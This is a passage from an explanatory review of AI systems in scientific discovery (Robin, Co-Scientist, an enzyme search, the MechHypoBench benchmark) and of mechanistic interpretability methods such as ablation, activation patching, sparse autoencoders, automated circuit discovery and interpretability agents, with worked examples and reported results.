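The size of the effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues report that there was very little of it, so this step does not obviously explain the gap. The experiment also does not show that ripasudil is more potent than Y-27632, because the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration. The team says a definitive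 comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

These experiments show that the drugs make this type of cell take up more fluorescent beads. Robin had suggested labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, which are closer to what the cells engulf in the eye, but the team used beads because they were available. Two ROCK blockers had this effect, which is some evidence that they act by blocking ROCK.

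The evidence for the next step in the mechanism is weaker. Robin proposed measuring which genes became more active in cells treated with Y-27632. Its analysis picked out ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, because the gene's activity had tripled. The pump might help the cells to engulf more, or the cells might make more of it because they have engulfed more. Blocking ABCA1 and then giving the drug would help to distinguish these explanations. Ghareeb and colleagues say that further work must show whether the changes in gene activity are specific to the drug or follow from any large increase in engulfing.

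The novelty of Robin's hypothesis is also open to dispute. The preprint states that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. But it also cites earlier studies in which ROCK blockers improved engulfing by these cells, and other researchers had already suggested such drugs for the wet form. Robin connected this published effect to the dry disease and picked a drug that doctors already put in people's eyes. The earlier evidence makes the hypothesis less novel but more likely to be true. Some readers called the idea "obvious in retrospect". Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, replied in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the complaint meant people believed the result, and that what counts is whether it helps patients, which experiments on cells in a dish can't yet tell us.

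The preprint's abstract claimed "a novel treatment", but the abstract of the version *Nature* published in May 2026, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), refers more cautiously to promising candidates. The experiments had become stronger in the meantime. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports validation in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue.

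### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist produces hypotheses by having several copies of the Gemini model propose, criticise and rank ideas in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three biomedical problems. Experts guided the system and chose which ideas to test, and people ran all the experiments.

For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists picked five existing drugs from the system's top thirty. Three of them reduced the survival of cancer cells. Since experts made the final selection, the result doesn't show how often the system would succeed by itself. A harder test was limited to drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked.

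KIRA6 halved the survival of one leukaemia cell line, KG-1a, at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while a non-leukaemia comparison line needed 180 nanomolar for the same effect. Gottweis and colleagues see a possible treatment window in this 18-fold difference. But the other three leukaemia lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so two of the four were less sensitive to the drug than the comparison cells. The team interprets the results to mean that the drug may work best against the more primitive, stem-like forms of the disease, a new hypothesis based mainly on one cell line.

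Co-Scientist's proposal relied on KIRA6's ability to block a protein called IRE1α. The survival curves show that the drug kills cells, but they don't show that it does so by blocking IRE1α. Survival of cells without the protein when given the drug would be much better evidence for this mechanism. According to Co-Scientist's own review, the idea was moderately novel, since other researchers had already tried targeting IRE1α in this cancer, though not with KIRA6.

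In the second problem, liver fibrosis, the system suggested proteins that control gene activity, and experts selected three. In experiments run by people, drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small clumps of human liver tissue without poisoning the cells.

The third problem did concern a mechanism. Certain pieces of DNA, sometimes carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among bacteria inside shells like those of viruses. Biologists at Imperial College London had worked out, but not yet published, how the same pieces reach very different species. When they asked Co-Scientist, its top-ranked answer after two days matched their finding that the shells attach to tails from many different viruses, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria.

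Co-Scientist chose no experiments in this case, and the evidence for the mechanism came from the biologists. The exercise resembles a test with a planted mechanism, since the examiners knew the answer and the system did not. The inference from published work is impressive, but it answered a single question, chosen and framed by people who knew the answer. An investigator starting from nothing would first have to find that question.

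### New enzymes with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that agents had found a previously unknown system of enzymes by searching DNA data. The system's layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. About 950 agents took part, with what the company calls high-level direction from its scientists, and people did all the laboratory work. Anthropic states that the enzymes' function is still unknown, so the discovery does not yet explain a mechanism.

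A dispute over who made the discovery first followed within weeks, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. If so, the agents were not the first to notice the enzymes, and the other team's work would be further evidence that they exist.

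### Why laboratories are harder than simulations

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that a program can often check a candidate solution in mathematics immediately and at almost no cost, whereas a laboratory test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Adam could start a thousand growth experiments a day, but each could last up to five days. Robin's two rounds covered fifteen candidate treatments in total.

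A few trials are much less useful when measurements are noisy. Suppose identical cultures of yeast typically differ in growth by 10 per cent (one standard deviation), and deleting a gene slows growth by 20 per cent. Five or six cultures of each strain are usually enough to detect the difference. If the deletion slows growth by only 5 per cent, the experimenter needs about 60 of each. Gottweis and colleagues repeated each of their drug measurements three times, which can reveal a large effect but would miss many small ones.

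Laboratory interventions also have effects the experimenter doesn't intend. A drug may block several proteins, and the cell may respond by changing the activity of hundreds of genes. Deleting YIL033C may have removed an enzyme, a regulator or both. Experimenters can control only for side effects they have thought of, as Ghareeb and colleagues did by giving the comparison cells the solvent without the drug.

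Experimenters cannot set some variables at all, like the chemicals missing from King's first robot, and they fix others when they choose a material. Gottweis and colleagues tried seven drug combinations from Co-Scientist on two leukaemia cell lines. The drugs mostly reinforced each other in one line, but in the other they reinforced each other in some combinations and interfered in others. A conclusion drawn from either line alone would have been wrong about the other, and a patient's body differs from both in how it absorbs and breaks down drugs.

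### From realistic data to a known mechanism

Real data seldom come with a certain answer, so it is hard to measure how well agents do this kind of inference. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with MechHypoBench, a benchmark that combines real experimental conditions with known mechanisms. The team turned each mechanism, drawn from 244 papers in 14 scientific fields, into a set of equations. They then used the equations, with added noise, to simulate outcomes under the experimental conditions of 150 unrelated real data sets. The simulated data therefore keep the gaps and uneven sampling of real data.

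In a chemistry task, for example, the outcome might be how selectively a reaction makes the desired product. Selectivity depends on the concentration of an ingredient, the state of the catalyst's surface, how the catalyst was treated beforehand, and the stage of the reaction. The agent analyses the records and writes an explanation in its own words, but it cannot run new experiments. Each variable's role is known, so the main difficulty is working out how their effects combine. More of the ingredient might increase selectivity on a fresh catalyst but reduce it on a used one.

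To score the explanation, a separate language model uses it, without the data, to predict whether the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The comparisons it predicts are withheld from the agent. A task counts as hard if a simple method based on each variable's overall trend gets at least six of ten such predictions wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

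| Explanation supplied | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| By GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| By AI-Scientist-v2, using GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2 | 43.8 |
| By Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7 | 28.8 |
| Mechanism from a different task | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| None | 16.7 | 16.8 |

An agent's score is most fairly compared with the score for a written description of the true mechanism, because even a correct description loses some points when it is read. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23 points below that description on easy tasks and 34 points below it on hard ones. AI-Scientist-v2, which adds a research workflow to a model, did slightly worse than the same model in a general coding agent.

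On hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's explanations scored lower than an explanation of the wrong mechanism, perhaps partly because agents had 30 minutes and often failed to deliver a valid answer. Xie and colleagues scored missing or invalid answers as blank explanations. Between 11 and 86 of the 300 answers were missing or invalid, depending on the set-up.

In a follow-up on 40 tasks, Xie and colleagues gave two of the agents a ready-made summary of how outcomes varied with the conditions. Their scores rose by 10 points, although the summary contained only information already in the data, so the agents had evidently overlooked useful patterns. Telling the agents to keep structured notes of their own findings and evidence added only about two points, because they could not record patterns they had not noticed. Even with the summaries, they remained well short of the true mechanisms.

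## What interventions can be made inside a neural network?

A researcher can precisely replace the output of a single component in a neural network, whereas a drug may block several of a cell's proteins at once. The hard part is choosing the replacement, because it affects what the result means.

Researchers developed many of these techniques on short, unfinished sentences. A standard example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, an early language model, usually continues with "Mary". A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable.

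### Ablation

Ablation switches a component off. The simplest form, zero ablation, replaces the component's output with zeros. If the model then fails at a task, it needed something in that output, but not necessarily anything specific to the task. For example, the component might only have signalled that the text is in English.

Zero is also an arbitrary value. If a component's output is always around 5, later layers may have come to depend on that value, and setting it to zero disturbs them even if the component carries no information about the sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results on GPT-2 small and suspected this was why.

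Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps anything that is constant. One name always occurs twice in the original sentences, so averaging over them would have preserved information about the repetition, which the model needs. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence pattern to keep the grammar intact.

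### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. The researcher first runs the model on the original ("clean") sentence and saves the component's output. Suppose this sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". The researcher then runs the model on an altered ("corrupted") sentence, and runs the corrupted sentence again with the saved output inserted. The logit differences in this table are invented.

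| Run | Sentence | Component's output | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "... John gave a drink to" | its own | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | "... Mary gave a drink to" | its own | −1.0 |
| Patched | "... Mary gave a drink to" | from the clean run | 2.0 |

The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 75%

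The model now ranks "Mary" above "John", although "John" is the correct answer. The component's output evidently depends on which name occurs twice, and changing that output alone reverses the answer.

This doesn't mean that the component contributes 75 per cent of the effect. Another component further along the same route might restore 80 per cent, because its clean output already includes the effect of the earlier one. The difference could also have risen because the patch lowered the logit for "John" without raising the one for "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise checking the two answers separately. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

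Patching reveals only components whose outputs differ between the two sentences. Both sentences contain the same two names in the same opening clause, and both should end with a name. A component that detects that a name should come next will have nearly the same output on both, so patching it changes little, however important it is. To find where the model represents the names, a researcher could use a second sentence with different names, such as Alice and Bob.

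The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Inserting a clean output tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and inserting a corrupted output tests whether the clean one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B, which are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted one.

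| How C works | Clean A inserted into the corrupted run | Corrupted A inserted into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | no effect | C fails |
| C needs only one of them | C works | no effect |

An experimenter who patched in only one direction would miss A in one of these two networks. Similarly, the lamp box required both tests because cutting the wire and forcing it live gave different information.

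Patching a component's output normally affects every later component that uses it. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections, so it can show whether component A influences the model's output directly or only through component B.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from GPT-2 small's answer. They published a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, out of 144 heads in the model. Its three main classes correspond to three steps:

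1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's average logit difference of 3.56 when the researchers mean-ablated all the other heads. They also used the circuit to predict how the model could fail. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John, the name already repeated, had no such effect.

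The circuit failed a harder test, in which the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The results stayed close for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found some that left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. So the whole model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. Simpler methods find even less. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, using the same kind of corrupted sentence as in the example, they detected only one of the three name mover heads.

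### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching can also test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, write the algorithm as a structural causal model and pair each of its internal variables with a part of the network. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs a "base" input but gives one part the value it would have on a "source" input. The experimenter does this to the network and the algorithm alike. If swapping matching parts gives the same answer in both for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy measures partial success:

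accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm agree / all swaps

In one of their examples, a tiny network computes "A and B", where each input is 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B

h₂ = 0.05A + 0.5B

output = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1

The network is right on all four inputs, because the sum exceeds 1 only when A = B = 1, where it is 1.05. The proposed algorithm copies A into a variable V₁ and B into V₂, then returns "V₁ and V₂". To test it, we match h₁ with V₁ and h₂ with V₂.

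If we run the base input A = 0, B = 1 but swap in the first variable's value from the source input A = 1, B = 0, the algorithm and the network give different answers. In the algorithm, V₁ is now 1 and V₂ is still 1, so the answer is true. In the network, h₁ is now 0.45 and h₂ is still 0.5. Their sum is 0.95, so the answer is false. The answers differ because h₁ carries information about A and also a little about B, which the network needs.

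There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm agree on 26 of them, an accuracy of 81.25 per cent. The algorithm returns "false" after 24 of the swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75 per cent. An interchange score therefore needs to be judged against a baseline. In eight of the swaps, base and source are the same input, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that the measure is ordinary accuracy in such cases.

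Networks often spread a variable across many neurons, so the part of the network that matches the variable need not be a single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activations to a new set of axes and then swaps values along those axes.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers without an algorithm in mind can look for meaningful directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe the target model's activations as a sum of a few features. Barez and colleagues give the standard form. An encoder turns the activations h into a longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder uses z to reconstruct h:

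z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so that most of them stay at zero on any one input. Each column dᵢ of W_out is a direction in the model's activity, usually with its length fixed at 1. Without that limit, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate.

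To label a feature, researchers or language models collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. They are only observing the model at this stage. To intervene, they add the feature's direction to the activations, which is called steering:

h′ = h + αdᵢ

α sets the strength. The formula follows from the decoder, because raising zᵢ by α changes the reconstruction by αdᵢ. Adding αdᵢ to h rather than to the reconstruction preserves what the autoencoder did not reconstruct. Setting α to −zᵢ removes the feature's contribution.

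If adding a "bridge" direction to a model's activity makes it write about bridges, the addition is sufficient to produce that change at that strength. Removing the feature from passages about bridges would help to show whether the model also uses this direction when it ordinarily writes about them. If removing it has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because autoencoders often learn several features for one concept. A specific feature can also activate in place of a general one, so that the general feature does not activate on some of the inputs it should respond to.

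### Automating the search

Researchers found the indirect-object circuit through a long series of manual experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of search with an algorithm called ACDC. A person still chooses the behaviour, the clean and corrupted inputs, and a threshold τ, but doesn't need a hypothesis about which parts of the network matter.

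ACDC treats the network as a graph. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, because each component's output can reach every later component. The algorithm prunes them as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph and take the component nearest the output.
2. Cut one of the connections leading into it, by replacing what the connection carries with its value on the corrupted input.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
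4. If the cut increased this distance by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the connection.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then move to the next component back.

For example, suppose τ is 0.01 and the current distance is 0.020. A cut that raises the distance to 0.026 becomes permanent. If the next cut raises it to 0.050, ACDC restores the connection. ACDC compares each cut with the current graph rather than the full model, so a hundred small increases could add up to almost 1. If either of two connections is enough by itself, ACDC can cut the one it tests first, and the other then becomes indispensable.

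On sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. In other tasks, the result depended heavily on the threshold, the measure of performance and the corrupted inputs. When the task was to identify indirect objects, ACDC missed heads that lower the right answer's score unless the threshold was very small. The result also depends on the choice of examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that a search can merge two mechanisms into a single circuit that reproduces the behaviour well, if the model uses one mechanism for some examples and the other for the rest.

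ACDC starts from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) asked whether a system could learn to prune and then apply that skill to behaviours it had not seen. The system is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. It isn't a language model and doesn't form hypotheses.

A fast filter first estimates how much each connection in GPT-2 small matters and keeps the top 3,000. At each step, the learner can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cut every connection out of one component, or stop. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks but falls steeply if the circuit's faithfulness drops below a target. Faithfulness is

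f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the circuit's distance from the full model and KL_cut is the distance with every connection cut. A perfect match scores 1.

Khadka trained the learner on twelve variants of three tasks and tested it on seven new behaviours. On simple syllogisms, it returned a circuit of 1,175 connections with a faithfulness of 0.83. After brief extra training on that behaviour, it returned one of 290 connections with a faithfulness of 0.92. A learner trained from scratch on a new behaviour, for more than twice as long, usually kept a much larger circuit, which is good evidence that some of the pruning skill transfers.

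The table compares the size of each circuit and the number of times each method had to run GPT-2 small to find it. All the circuits have a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

| Behaviour | ACDC: connections | ACDC: runs | MechRL: connections | MechRL: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater than | 84 | 4,383 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 290 | 2,446 |

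The MechRL figures leave out about 600,000 runs used in the original training and, for the syllogism, about 40,000 used in the extra training. ACDC also found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. So the learner does not yet save computation or give a simpler explanation.

Khadka also reports that the circuits contain most of the previously identified components, such as 11 of the 12 for making verbs agree with their subjects. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit with hundreds of connections could involve most of the model's 156 heads and MLP layers. But random circuits of the same size failed to reproduce the behaviours, so the choice of connections matters.

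### Finding a component and explaining it

ACDC and MechRL show where a computation happens. They return a diagram of connections but don't describe what passes along them, and Khadka states that MechRL automates only the search. Explaining what a component does requires different experiments.

Wang and colleagues, for example, thought that the name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to. They found that these heads gave "Mary", or its equivalent in other sentences, 59 per cent of their attention on average. They then calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. A head could fail these tests and still belong in the circuit, which would mean that the diagram was correct but the explanation of what the head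 does was wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave the task of explaining what components do to a language-model agent with patching tools.

### States that never normally occur

An intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the network's behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they compared two ways of corrupting a sentence. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent its key words. The other replaces a word with a similar one, as in the example with Mary and John.

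In a test of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, adding noise made a group of MLP layers near layer 16 look especially important. Substituting words instead gave a peak between a fifth and a half as high. In the indirect-object task, noise made one of the duplicate token heads appear to harm performance, although earlier evidence suggested that it helps. The head normally attends from the second "John" to the first, and noise largely destroyed this pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend substituting words, though they call their evidence tentative.

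Using values from real inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the network for "A and B", all six disagreements occur at combinations of h₁ and h₂ that no input produces. Zeros can also work better. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers built to run known programs. It did badly when they used corrupted inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when they used zeros. A finding is more credible if it holds under several kinds of replacement.

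### Components that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over copying the name. They suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had led the model to develop these backups.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked answer, also lowered it by less. Because of these two changes, the model's output shows only part of the damage from the ablation.

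Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 per cent for the share of a lost contribution that the backups restore. If a head adds 2.0 to a logit and the backups replace 1.4 of it, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.6. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a component was doing nothing. Researchers can guard against this mistake by measuring what the component adds directly to the logits, ablating suspected backups together with it, and patching in both directions.

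### Features that respond without controlling

In one version of the lamp box, the wire W was live exactly when the lamp was lit but played no part in lighting it. A feature can likewise be active whenever a model produces a certain output without helping to cause that output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls sparse autoencoders correlational because they find patterns in activity, and only an intervention can show whether the model's output depends on those patterns.

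What a component responds to can be misleading about its effect, as the indirect-object circuit shows for whole heads rather than features. Two heads attend to "Mary" much as the name movers do, but they lower the logit for "Mary". Someone who knew only what these heads respond to would probably expect them to raise it.

Later layers can also undo what a feature contributes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of the seven families of language models studied on ordinary text, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. GPT-2 was one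 of the two exceptions, so this pattern doesn't explain its backup heads.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs a very large α because of such corrections, but they did not test this on individual features. If they are right, a feature that is easy to detect in one layer may have largely disappeared by the next. Raising α enough to overcome the correction can also push the model into states it never normally enters, so a dramatic change in its output is poor evidence that it ordinarily uses the feature. Better evidence would be to remove the feature on inputs where it is naturally active, and to check that a random direction of the same length doesn't have the same effect.

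## How well do AI agents explain the parts of a neural network?

Wang and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to explain 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers, and a sparse autoencoder can list more than a hundred thousand features for one layer of a newer model. People cannot examine this many parts by hand, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models.

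### Labels without experiments

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried this on all of those neurons. GPT-4 read passages of text with the neuron's activation at each token, then wrote a short label such as "movies, characters, and entertainment". To score the label, the team had a language model predict the neuron's activations from the label alone, then compared the predictions with the real activations. In this method, known as one-shot labelling, the language model proposes a hypothesis from examples it did not choose and runs no experiments.

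According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, GPT-4's labels for about 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's responses to them.

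*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gave the same labels two harder tests. The first checked whether a neuron responds to all the texts that mention the concept in its label and to no others. The second checked whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Even the labels held with the most confidence had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no causal effect.

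### Agents that choose their own inputs

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) let the language model run experiments. They built more than 2,000 black-box functions with planted mechanisms, including formulas, operations on strings, and the artificial neurons that Gordon describes. Each artificial neuron uses another language model, Vicuna, instructed to judge whether a word is associated with a certain concept. The function returns the probability of "yes".

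In one run much like Gordon's example, where the planted concept was road transport, an agent using GPT-4 did try "train". The word scored only 0.13, against 0.98 for "car" and "bus" and 0.41 for "bicycle". The agent still concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles, although the low score for "train" should have led it to a narrower description.

To score each description of an artificial neuron, an evaluator model used it to pick which of three words the neuron responds to. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The GPT-4 agent scored 56 per cent. When GPT-4 was instead given the neuron's responses to ten words, two of them related to the neuron's concept, it scored 89 per cent without running any experiments. Adding experiments to the ten words did not improve the score. Experiments did help with functions that map one fact to another, such as one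 that maps a country to its capital, with exceptions for one continent. On these functions, GPT-4 scored 74 per cent with examples alone, 78 per cent with experiments alone and 92 per cent with both.

Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the agents' weak result on neurons to a narrow search. Agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a neuron that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. As with the lock that opens for only one sequence of digits, an investigator who never gets a positive response has nothing to build on. Across the whole benchmark, the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately.

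*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) describes MAIA, a later agent that studies networks that process images and has a tool for this problem. It can look up the real images that most activate a neuron, then generate or edit images to test what the neuron responds to. If the top images all show dogs on grass, for example, an agent could generate a dog on a beach and a lawn without a dog. MAIA's results were comparable to those of human experimenters.

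Such an agent was still difficult to run. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) repeated the method with a newer model, GPT-4o, and got no description on the first attempt for about ten neurons in one network and twenty in another. Three open-source models failed to write code that would run.

### Rival labels for one feature

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the loop to features inside Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. The paper's system, InterpAgent, starts from a one-shot label and keeps several competing explanations. For each explanation, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, then runs all 24 through the target model.

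InterpAgent then ranks the explanations on seven measures. Some compare the feature's activations on the two groups of prompts. Others use a language model, for example by having it use the explanation to pick out the texts that activate the feature. InterpAgent averages the ranks, looks at where an explanation did worst, and proposes a revision. If two different explanations do about equally well, it reports both, since many features respond to more than one thing. It did this for a feature that might represent either code and equations or medical research.

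For another feature, the one-shot label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Prompts written to fit this label activated the feature no more than the controls did. The agent then noticed that the texts activating the feature were in French, and its best revision was informal French in discussions of technology. Prompts based on that explanation activated the feature far more than their controls. But all four revisions kept the technology theme. Testing informal French about cooking would help show whether the feature depends on that theme.

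Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each one-shot label with four successive revisions and counted how often it still ranked first.

| Model that wrote the labels | Features | One-shot label ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They present these figures as a consistent gain over one-shot labels, but the table does not show that a revision is usually better than the label it replaced. Each one-shot label was ranked against four others, so it would come first 20 per cent of the time if all five were equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and with GPT-4o mini the one-shot label won more often than the average revision.

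InterpAgent could still gain by keeping the best of five labels if it ranks them reliably, but its results for the French feature give some reason for doubt. Two revised labels for that feature had almost identical wording, yet the prompts for one activated the feature 2.2 standard deviations more than the controls did, while the prompts for the other activated it 0.7 standard deviations less. The agent writes new prompts for each label, so the prompts may explain the difference. Scoring every label on the same set of new texts would be a fairer comparison.

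The evidence is better for the part of InterpAgent that searches for relevant neurons or features by comparing groups of prompts. Other researchers had spent about a day analysing by hand how a small transformer closes quotation marks in Python code, and identified four important neurons. In under two minutes, InterpAgent found two of them, one for double quotes and one for single quotes. One of the neurons it missed responds to both kinds, so comparing double-quote prompts with single-quote prompts could not reveal it.

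### Networks trained to follow a program

Nobody has an authoritative list of what Gemma's features represent, which makes explanations of them hard to score. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid this problem with AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small transformers with planted circuits. An earlier project, InterpBench, made the networks as follows:

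1. A person writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of attention heads and MLPs.
2. A compiler called Tracr converts the program into the weights of a transformer, so that each variable in the program has a known location.
3. Compiled weights look unnatural, so researchers train another transformer to have the same circuit. They train it to match the compiled program under the interchange interventions that Geiger and colleagues devised. Training also penalises any contribution from components outside the circuit.

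The resulting weights resemble those of an ordinary network, but the program still specifies what each component in the circuit should do. Khan and colleagues described all 163 of these components and assigned each one a role tag from a set of five. Most of the circuits are tiny, and the average is about two components.

One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x":

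is_x(i) = 1 if token i is "x", and 0 otherwise

output(t) = (is_x(1) + ... + is_x(t)) / t

| Position | Token | is_x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | a | 0 | 1/3 |

In the trained network, the MLP in the first layer computes is_x. An attention head in the second layer then averages the values by giving equal weight to every position so far. The MLP has the tag "indicator", which means that it detects a property of a single token, and the head has the tag "aggregator", which means that it summarises several positions. The other tags are "router" (copies content between positions), "mapper" (transforms the value at one position) and "combiner" (merges several signals).

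### HYVE at work

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain") to work out these roles. They tell it which components belong to the circuit and give it a few example inputs and outputs, but do not tell it the task. HYVE examines one component at a time.

In the run they describe for the MLP, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, HYVE began by recording the MLP's outputs for the tokens "x", "a", "b" and "c" and measuring the distances between them. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the others differed from each other by at most 0.07. HYVE hypothesised that the MLP detects whether a token is "x".

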